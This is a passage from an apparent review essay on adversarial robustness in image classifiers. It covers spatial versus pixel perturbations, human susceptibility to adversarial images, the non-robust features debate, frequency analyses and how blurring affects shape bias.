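| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

Deformations and pixel perturbations require different search methods. Following the gradient of the angle and position left the standard network with 62.7% accuracy, because the loss rises and falls irregularly as a picture turns and the attack gets stuck on a minor peak. Ten random guesses reduced accuracy to 20.1%. Guessing is practical for deformations because there are only three numbers to choose. With thousands of pixel values, guessing is hopeless, but following the gradient works reliably.

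### Training for one and testing the other

Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training against pixel perturbations barely made their CIFAR-10 network more robust to rotations and shifts. On MNIST, it reduced worst-case accuracy on rotated and shifted images from 26% to 1%. When they combined the two kinds of attack, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses, and they concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent.

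If the texture explanation is right, learning to tolerate deformations should protect a network against pixel changes. Alaifari and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training two networks on their deformation attack. PGD with pixel changes of up to 0.3 still fooled both networks every time. Training on PGD, however, reduced the success rate of the deformation attack from nearly 100% to 6.7% for one network and 20.4% for the other. This protected the networks against deformations better than training on deformations did.

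That seems to conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that PGD training makes MNIST networks more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. The results probably differ because Alaifari and colleagues' attack makes fine local adjustments along a digit's strokes, while a rotation or shift moves the entire digit. Both are deformations, but a defence against one may not help against the other.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, studied random rotations instead of worst-case ones, so their test is closer to measuring tolerance of everyday rotations. The table shows the accuracy of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 after different kinds of training. The test rotations covered the full 360 degrees, and the PGD budget was 8/255.

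| Training | Unaltered | Randomly rotated | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, then rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Rotations, then adversarial | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Both, with gradually increasing difficulty | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Training on rotations raised accuracy on rotated pictures by 50 percentage points but did not improve accuracy under PGD. In the fourth row, retraining an adversarially robust network on rotations removed its adversarial robustness completely. Training in the reverse order removed the tolerance of rotations. Part of this is ordinary forgetting, since the second stage of training no longer reinforced what the network had learned in the first.

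The standard network already had almost no accuracy under PGD, so the first two rows cannot show whether tolerance of rotations makes a network more fragile. Kamath and colleagues therefore also tested smaller perturbation budgets, and found that robustness declined as they trained on larger rotations. The average distance from a picture to the nearest input the network labelled differently also shrank. Conversely, adversarial training with larger budgets reduced tolerance of rotations and shifts.

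They also proved that a trade-off must exist in a simple artificial setting. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features, each of which leans only slightly towards the label. A spatial transformation rotates the order of the weak features and leaves the strong one in place. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* allows the attacker to change each feature by up to $4/\sqrt{d}$, exactly enough to reverse the lean of every weak feature. If a classifier's accuracy on transformed inputs is at least $1-\eta$, then

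$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; 1-\frac{(1-p)(1-\eta)}{p}$$

With $p = 0.75$ and 95% accuracy on transformed inputs, accuracy under attack cannot exceed about 68%. A classifier needs the weak features to get beyond 75%, and the attacker can reverse those features. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 75% of the time, even on transformed or attacked inputs. The theorem therefore rules out high accuracy on both transformed and attacked inputs in this setting, but allows moderate accuracy on both. Tramèr (2019) had already proved a similar trade-off between pixel and spatial perturbations in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

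Real pictures may not resemble this setting, and the last row of the table shows that better training can reduce the conflict. The network in that row kept a fair amount of both kinds of robustness but lost considerable ordinary accuracy. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) similarly reports that, in most settings, the best joint training gave less robustness than training for one kind of attack. Spatial robustness alone seems to reduce ordinary accuracy less. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) argues that, under certain assumptions about the data, it need not reduce ordinary accuracy at all.

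### A claim that symmetry is enough

The main recent evidence on the other side comes from equivariant networks, whose design guarantees that rotating the input changes the internal responses predictably. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found such networks less vulnerable to geometric attacks, as one would expect. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that this symmetry also protects against pixel perturbations.

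A ten-layer network in which every convolution respects rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, trained without adversarial examples, kept an accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255). An adversarially trained network without the symmetry kept 54.0%. If this result holds up, building in tolerance of one spatial change brings nearly as much robustness as adversarial training.

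There are good reasons for doubt. Wang and colleagues used only the single-step gradient attack and PGD, and no attack designed for this architecture. Their theory doesn't explain the result either. They divide a perturbation into a part that moves the picture towards its rotated versions and a part that does not, and they state in their proof that symmetry does not constrain the second part. With rotations in steps of 90 degrees, a picture has only four versions, which usually lie far apart, so practically every small perturbation belongs to the unconstrained part.

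Their other results are also uneven. Networks with symmetry only in the early layers did poorly in several tests. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures with an attack of 0.01, the version with both rotation and scale symmetry averaged 3.0%, below the 7.3% of an ordinary network. Kamath and colleagues had also tested rotation-equivariant networks and found that their adversarial robustness declined with training on larger rotations, as it did in ordinary networks. The 52.4% result is weak evidence until it has been tested with an adaptive attack.

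### Whether the inference holds

Tolerance to deformations does not imply adversarial robustness. The checkerboard classifier is a logical counterexample, and in practice PGD still reduced the accuracy of the networks trained on deformations or rotations to zero. The evidence about people also comes from bends, rotations and redrawings that nobody optimised to fool them.

Training a network on rotated pictures doesn't teach it to see shape as people do, and none of these networks is a good model of human shape perception. A defender of the texture explanation can point this out, but only by giving up deformation tolerance as evidence. If representing objects by their shape protects people from small perturbations, it must do so through some property of that representation other than deformation tolerance, and we can't identify that property from how easily people recognise a curled-up cat.

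## Whether adversarial images also mislead people

The last premise of the texture explanation is that small perturbations do not fool people. Researchers cannot attack a person's visual system directly, so they test this premise by making perturbations with networks and showing them to people. A perturbation that sways people counts against the premise, but failing to find one does not confirm it, because people may still be vulnerable to patterns that nobody knows how to find.

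### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another viewer. They also added a layer to the front of each network to blur the outer parts of the picture, roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, four times the common limit of 8. People could see the added pattern but, with enough time, could generally still name the object.

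In each session, people had to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the pattern's strength and general look, but it no longer fitted the picture. The flipped patterns changed how two further networks classified fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the unflipped patterns did so for 57% to 89%.

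People did worse with the fitted pattern than with the flipped one in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for each pair of categories. On average, their error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher. In another condition, neither available answer was correct, so people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the perturbation's target more than half the time for all three pairs, so the patterns did more than make pictures harder to see.

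Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback between stages of the visual system might protect people who have more time. But in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report a later test of 50 people with no time limit. Participants still made more errors with fitted patterns (13.5%) than with flipped ones (8.9%). This may simply be because the fitted patterns covered parts of the animal that the flipped ones left visible.

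### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess its labels, with no time limit. Seven of the eight experiments had 200 participants each, and the other had 400, all recruited online. Many of the pictures were fooling images, which are abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Unlike adversarial examples, they contain no original object for people to recognise.

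Zhou and Firestone reported that most people matched the machine more often than chance, including 88% of people in a test with 48 possible labels. In a 2020 reply, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that two matches in 48 attempts were enough to count as agreement. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded people would also agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated how often the average person gave the machine's answer:

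| Pictures and task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, match one of 8 pictures to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
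| Altered digits, 9 wrong answers to choose from | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, 2 labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an adversarial surface, 2 labels | 59.6% | 50% |

People's agreement with the network was above chance in every test but often low. Dujmović and colleagues thought people were making educated guesses from simple features such as colour. One fooling image, which a network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. Most random alternatives are neither orange nor curved, so "volcano" is the obvious guess. To make guessing harder, the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, and chose similarly difficult alternatives for nine other images. In a test of 200 people, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives but 28.5% with the harder ones, where chance was 25%. The network had chosen its labels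 from 1,000 possibilities with over 99% confidence.

They also made new static-like images with a standard attack on AlexNet and ResNet-18, and people matched these to the networks' labels no better than chance. People tended not to agree with the networks even on images that several networks labelled alike. For one such set, two randomly chosen networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

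Zhou and Firestone distinguished looking like something from looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, for example, without anyone taking it for one. They did not claim that people really saw the objects, and they doubted that people could find the gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' well-known example, in which a faint perturbation makes a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The experiments therefore show that people can sometimes work out why a network gave an answer, but they provide little evidence about whether the same picture would fool people.

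### Small biases in forced choices

Veerabadran and colleagues used much fainter perturbations, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255. Each of their three main experiments tested about 390 people online. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given object. In one experiment, the control was again a flipped perturbation, this time flipped left to right.

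Another experiment compared perturbations with different targets. People might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked either which was more cat-like or which was more truck-like. They tended to pick the copy that matched the question, so they weren't simply choosing the sharper or cleaner one.

The effect was small. With changes of at most 2 steps, people chose the matching copy 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still clearly saw the original object.

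A standard model of forced choice shows how little evidence such a result requires. Suppose a person's impression of how cat-like a picture is varies randomly from one look to the next, with a standard deviation of 1. The perturbation raises the average impression of one copy by $d$, and the person picks whichever copy seems more cat-like. The chance of picking the perturbed copy is then

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

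where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $P$ to be 52%, $d$ needs to be only about 0.07, far too little to make an omelette look like a cat.

Veerabadran and colleagues' other tests make it unlikely that people really saw a cat in 4% of trials and guessed in the rest, which would also make them right 52% of the time. People made few mistakes when classifying single perturbed pictures, even with changes of up to 16 steps, and the effect did not come from a handful of unusual pictures.

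People can therefore show a bias in a forced choice without misperceiving the object. To show that they misperceive it, an experiment should at least let them name the original object and give them time to see it properly. Ideally, it should also let them answer "none of these".

### Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks

The strongest evidence that perturbations can change what people see comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They made perturbations with a standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained versions, then showed the resulting pictures to 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards. People then had unlimited time to choose from nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab, which included the picture's original category.

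Perturbations from the best adversarially trained network, with an L2 budget of 30, made people give a wrong answer about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief viewing doesn't explain the result.

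The controls rule out some simple explanations. According to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random noise begins to impair people's recognition only at an L2 distance of about 30. Blending in real photographs of the target category within the same budget did not make people choose that category, so the network's changes were much more efficient than mixing two pictures.

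These were large perturbations by the usual standards of the field. Gaziv and colleagues note that attacks on networks typically use L2 budgets of 3 or less, while two natural photographs are typically about 130 apart. An L2 distance of 30 in a 224 by 224 colour picture corresponds to a root-mean-square change of

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 20 steps out of 255. The total change is therefore smaller than if every value moved by the 32 steps that Elsayed and colleagues allowed, but it had a much larger effect.

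One might object that the attack turned the picture into a picture of something else rather than fooling people. An adversarial example is supposed to leave the original object visible, and most people no longer reported that object. Elsayed and colleagues could answer a similar objection because people with more time still recognised their pictures, but Gaziv and colleagues cannot give that answer, at least for viewing times up to 800 milliseconds.

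This objection also creates a problem for the texture explanation, which relies on the premise that small perturbations do not fool people. The premise is true by definition if "small" means that people's answers stay the same, but if "small" is measured by L2 distance, it becomes false somewhere below 30. A similar problem arises with other attacks, since *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people often misclassify attacked CIFAR-10 pictures too.

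### Newer studies of people and brains

Nine answer options still exclude many answers people might give, and Gaziv and colleagues averaged over people who may be misled by different images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) addresses these individual differences by generating images near the boundaries between a network's categories and using them to steer individual people's choices. Training the network on a group's answers to such images improved its predictions of the group by about 4%, and further training on one person's answers added about 2%. This is a step towards attacks on particular people, although a network trained to match someone's answers is a rough substitute for that person's visual system.

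Adversarially trained networks also make mistakes that people don't. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for pictures on which two such networks confidently disagree. They searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture $x$ that maximises

$$f_1(A \mid x)\; f_2(B \mid x)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to different categories $A$ and $B$, such as lion and race car. They made 1,008 such pictures with four networks, and 60 people chose between the two categories without a time limit.

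Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Other people's majority answers predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The networks' low scores are less striking than they look because a person's choice on each picture must match exactly one of two networks, which fixes the average across all four at 50%. A network that responded to the pictures as people do could still have scored far above the others, but none did.

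Better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more robust to attacks did not agree with people more often. These pictures are very unlike ordinary photographs, and adversarial training gives a network little guidance on such images. The result is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' work, but it shows that a network can find patterns that sway people without categorising images as people do.

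Recordings from monkeys show that faint changes to an image can affect the later stages of vision. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in object recognition. They fitted a network to the recordings and used it to design image changes that would excite a chosen group of neurons. In three examples, nearly imperceptible changes raised activity by more than its whole normal range. The monkeys only had to look at the pictures, so nobody knows whether they saw a different object.

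*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) compares adversarially trained and standard networks as models of human brain activity, and favours the adversarially trained ones. It uses existing brain scans of people looking at ordinary scenes, and acknowledges that the effect of targeted perturbations on human brain responses is unknown.

### Shape, texture or neither

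If people rely on shape, the perturbations that sway them should mostly alter shape. Elsayed and colleagues looked at their images and saw that some perturbations broke up the edges of objects, others strengthened edges or created new boundaries between textures, and others altered the texture itself. They did not run a controlled experiment to find out which of these changes mattered.

Two of Zhou and Firestone's tests allow a rough comparison between shape and texture. In the first, photographs had noisy patches in their corners that sometimes looked like miniature versions of the target object, and people chose the machine's label 73.5% of the time. In the second, 3D objects kept their shape and had only a misleading surface, and agreement fell to 59.6%. This drop would be expected if shape sways people more than texture does, but the tests also used different attacks, objects and labels.

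Veerabadran and colleagues tested this more directly by making perturbations with convolutional networks and with vision transformers, trained on the same pictures to almost the same accuracy. When people had to say which of two perturbed pictures looked more like the target, they reliably preferred the one made with transformers. The transformers had a somewhat higher shape bias than the convolutional networks (46.9% against 41.7%), and their perturbations had more edges, as measured by an edge detector. People also tended to prefer the perturbation with more edges in a pair.

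Veerabadran and colleagues take this as a sign that reliance on shape brings networks closer to human perception. The evidence is thin, because the two kinds of network differ in much more than shape bias, and the correlation between people's preferences and edge strength was only 0.16. Edges are also local, and nobody tested whether their arrangement mattered, for instance by shuffling pieces of the perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overall effect to complex statistical regularities in natural pictures, which include both shape and texture.

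The edges pose another problem for the texture explanation, which assumes that small perturbations corrupt texture and spare shape. Some of these perturbations, with changes of no more than 16 steps, ran along the contours of the original object. Gaziv and colleagues did not test whether their much more effective patterns worked through shape or texture.

### What remains of the premise

Small perturbations can fool people, but people are much harder to fool than standard networks. Perturbations generated using a standard network barely affect people even at an L2 distance of 30, ten times the usual limit for attacks on networks. The texture explanation still has to account for this difference, but it is a difference of degree.

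The evidence counts more strongly against the claim that shape-based recognition would cure adversarial vulnerability. People are the claim's main example of viewers who recognise objects by shape, yet a suitable perturbation can make most of them report the wrong animal. Copying human shape recognition could therefore at most reduce a network's vulnerability. Gaziv and colleagues found that a perturbation typically had to be about twice as strong to cause as many mistakes in people as in an adversarially trained network. This may overstate people's advantage, because the perturbations came from a network of the same type as the one they compared people with.

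Shape may not be the source of this advantage either. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people miss the faintest perturbations because their eyes are limited, and the change in the panda example is often too small to alter any pixel on a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make strange mistakes on patterns that people can see clearly. That is a good reply for fooling images, but the limits of eyesight may still explain why people miss faint perturbations. The effect of 2-step changes on people and the recordings from monkeys show that the eye transmits some faint patterns, though it may lose much of what a network can use.

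Veerabadran and colleagues list other possible reasons, including people's richer visual experience, the variety of tasks they use vision for, their knowledge of three-dimensional structure and feedback within the brain. Any of these could protect people whether or not they rely on shape.

Dujmović and colleagues nevertheless expect that networks that relied on shape, and on the relations between an object's parts, would not be vulnerable to attacks that seem so bizarre to people. Their experiments show that people and standard networks respond very differently to the same images. But the experiments did not change what any network relies on, so they do not test this prediction.

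## What small perturbations change in an image

The texture explanation assumes that small perturbations corrupt texture and spare shape. The main evidence for this so far is that an edge detector could still trace Borji's panda after an attack. This shows that the panda's edges remain in the image, but not which features the attack used to fool the network. They could be fur, an outline or a pattern people would never notice.

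### Features that a small perturbation can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks exploit patterns that really do help to classify ordinary photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one over the data. With two categories, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

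$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

A feature is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

An attacker can push this second average below zero for a useful but non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even if an attacker could reverse it.

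The second average is easy to calculate for a linear feature, which multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. With an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker moves every pixel against the sign of its weight:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The last term is the sum over pixels from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument. If this sum exceeds the feature's usefulness, the feature is non-robust. The formula is the same whether the weights detect a surface texture or an outline.

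A cue's contrast can matter more than whether it is a shape or a texture. Attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. If a zebra's stripes differ in brightness by 0.8, the attack leaves a difference of at least about 0.74, so the texture survives. But a grey cat may be only 0.02 brighter than the grey sofa behind it. The attacker can then erase the cat's outline by darkening the cat and lightening the sofa by 0.01 each, about a third of the limit.

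Non-robust features therefore need not be what people would call texture. The definition includes "how furry the picture is", but also a faint relation between scattered pixels that never repeats and that nobody can see.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues made training sets whose labels look wrong to people. They gave every training picture a new label and perturbed the picture until a standard network assigned it that label. The perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories. They then trained a new network on the perturbed pictures with the new labels and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

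In one version they chose the new labels at random. In the other they moved every label one place down the list of categories, so cats were labelled "deer" and dogs were labelled "frog". The table shows accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
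| Perturbed pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted labels provide the stricter test. A training picture of a cat, for example, is faintly perturbed towards "deer" and labelled "deer". The new network still labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. If it had learned only from what people can see, it would have called ordinary cats "deer" and got almost every picture wrong, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary photographs of deer.

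When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted labels. They had expected this because perturbations of that size rarely change such a network's prediction and so contain little evidence for the new label.

The results also suggest why an attack on one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted labels. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those labels.

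This is good evidence that ordinary attacks change predictive patterns, but it doesn't show that those patterns are texture. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes.

### Replies and later tests

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the online journal Distill in August 2019, examined whether the perturbations had also carried faint traces of robust features. For instance, an attack towards "deer" might make a picture slightly browner, and with random labels no other cue would consistently contradict it. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With random labels, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations had carried some information from robust features. With shifted labels it scored only 6.8%, so leakage doesn't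 explain the result of that stricter test.

Wallace (2019, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of CIFAR-10 test pictures right, and collected the 18,768 training pictures that it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures, with the first network's wrong labels, got 49.7% of the test pictures right. Wallace concludes that the labels pass on information about the first network, and that Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is a special case of this.

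Ilyas and colleagues replied that the second network learns features from the first. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the second can learn the same association. Their own results held across different architectures, so the second network could not simply have copied the first one's parameters. This seems a fair answer, though Wallace's experiment shows that learning from wrong labels is less mysterious than it first appears.

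Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced perturbations that carry no useful feature. The attack fools one network $f$ while keeping ten similar networks $f_i$, trained separately, on the correct label:

$$\min_{x'}\; L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here $t$ is the attacker's target label and $y$ is the correct one. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of pictures but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. Training on the new perturbations gave 2.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, while training on PGD perturbations gave 23.7%. Because the new perturbations contained nothing useful, the network trained on them learned to call cats "deer".

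So a network can have weaknesses of its own that don't reflect any pattern in the photographs. But as *Ironing Out the Squiggles* also notes, such weaknesses don't easily explain attacks that fool several networks.

Nakkiran also trained a network to distinguish all-black from all-white pictures, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network was extremely robust, as a classifier that used average brightness would be. Once it had also fitted the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed its classification of almost every test picture. These pictures contain no objects and no surface pattern apart from the noise, so the network's fragility can't come from relying on texture rather than shape.

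Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They used another method from Ilyas and colleagues' paper, which starts with an unrelated picture and adjusts the pixels until a network responds to it as it does to a given photograph. The result contains mainly non-robust features if the network is a standard one, and mainly robust features if it is adversarially trained.

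Li and colleagues trained networks on these pictures in four ways: with labels, with SimCLR, by filling in hidden patches and by removing noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached after the same training on the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 after training with labels but only 0.07 after SimCLR.

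Attacks followed the same pattern, transferring well between different architectures trained with labels but poorly between networks trained for different tasks, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts suited to one kind of training. Their conclusion makes it harder to equate non-robust features with visible texture, because fur or brickwork should also help a network to fill in hidden patches. It doesn't refute the experiment with shifted labels, since a shortcut can still predict the label.

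Li and colleagues also questioned whether removing non-robust features from the data makes a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on such data gave 21.9% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with zero after training on the original photographs. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, and found only limited robustness (12.4% in one test with an L-infinity budget of 4/255). Non-robust features in the data therefore seem to explain only part of a network's vulnerability.

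### Fine detail and coarse detail

Another way to describe a perturbation is by its spatial frequency, which *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) defines as the rate at which intensity changes across neighbouring pixels. The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves of light and dark. Low frequencies are broad waves that capture large patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground. High frequencies change every pixel or two, as in the earlier checkerboard example.

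The distinction between high and low frequencies differs from the one between texture and shape. A zebra's broad stripes are a texture with a fairly low frequency, and a sharp outline needs high frequencies as well as low ones.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. They show eight pictures for which a ResNet-18 misclassifies the low-frequency part, which looks almost unchanged to people, but correctly classifies the high-frequency part, in which people can barely see anything. Removing the fine detail from such a picture is an adversarial perturbation if the limit on perturbation size allows it.

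Eight chosen examples don't show how often this happens, and another of their tests suggests that coarse detail is more useful overall. They trained networks on either the low frequencies of pictures, which carry the coarse detail, or the high frequencies, and tested them on whole pictures. The networks trained on low frequencies got 62% to 77% right, depending on the cutoff between low and high, while those trained on high frequencies got only 9% to 20%. The high-frequency networks may have done badly partly because whole pictures look so different from the ones they had trained on.

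Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided this mismatch by filtering the test pictures too. Networks reached about 50% accuracy on ImageNet from high-frequency detail that is nearly invisible to people, and over 30% from low frequencies when the pictures looked like blobs of colour. Both frequency ranges therefore contain useful evidence that people would struggle to interpret.

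Yin and colleagues also added waves of fixed strength to pictures, one at a time, and recorded how often networks failed. Standard networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, so their weakness extends well beyond the finest detail. Some waves raised the error rate on ImageNet above 90%, although people could still see what the pictures showed.

Researchers disagree about which frequencies attacks use. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports that attackers mainly target high frequencies, and attributes the fragility of standard networks to their reliance on high frequencies. Yin and colleagues also find that perturbations against standard networks tend towards high frequencies. But *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations remain harmful when a filter removes either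 their high or low frequencies. The mix of frequencies also depends on the data and the network. For example, perturbations against a network that favoured low frequencies were concentrated in those frequencies.

These findings are consistent with each other if attackers exploit whatever features the network uses. In that case, Wei Dai's impression that networks put too much weight on fine detail has some support, but training a network to ignore that detail may only lead attackers to change broader patterns instead.

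Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, compared the frequencies that people and networks use to recognise objects. They added noise to photographs in one frequency band at a time to find where it disrupted recognition. The range of bands where it did, called a channel, was two to four times as wide in networks as in people. Noise at frequencies above and below the human channel therefore impaired networks but not people.

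Properties of a network's channel accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and 66% of the variation in robustness among adversarially trained ones. Subramanian and colleagues suggest narrowing the channel to make networks more robust, but acknowledge that they haven't shown that a wide channel causes fragility. In their own results, adversarial training improved robustness while making the channel even wider, which fits poorly with their suggestion.

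### Blurring a picture raises shape bias

If fine detail draws networks towards texture, removing it should raise their shape bias without retraining. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested this by blurring the test images, mainly using OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large CLIP model. The table gives this model's shape bias on the cue-conflict images, its accuracy on a collection of distorted and unusual images, and its error consistency with people, who saw the images unblurred for 200 milliseconds.

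| | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 72% | 0.43 |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.60 | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.91 | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.96 | 72% | 0.37 |

Blurring alone gave the network the same shape bias as people. It worked for almost every network that Wolff and colleagues tried, including a standard ResNet-101, whose shape bias reached 0.8. The result also undermines an earlier explanation that Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures, had a shape bias of 0.99 because it had learned to generate them. Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, as blurring does.

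A high shape bias can therefore depend as much on the input a network receives as on what it has learned. The same may be partly true of people. Wolff and colleagues found that the best blur roughly matches how the eye and early visual system filter out fine detail during a brief glimpse. This filtering happens before the brain has represented any shape, and it may explain some of the difference between people and networks on cue-conflict images.

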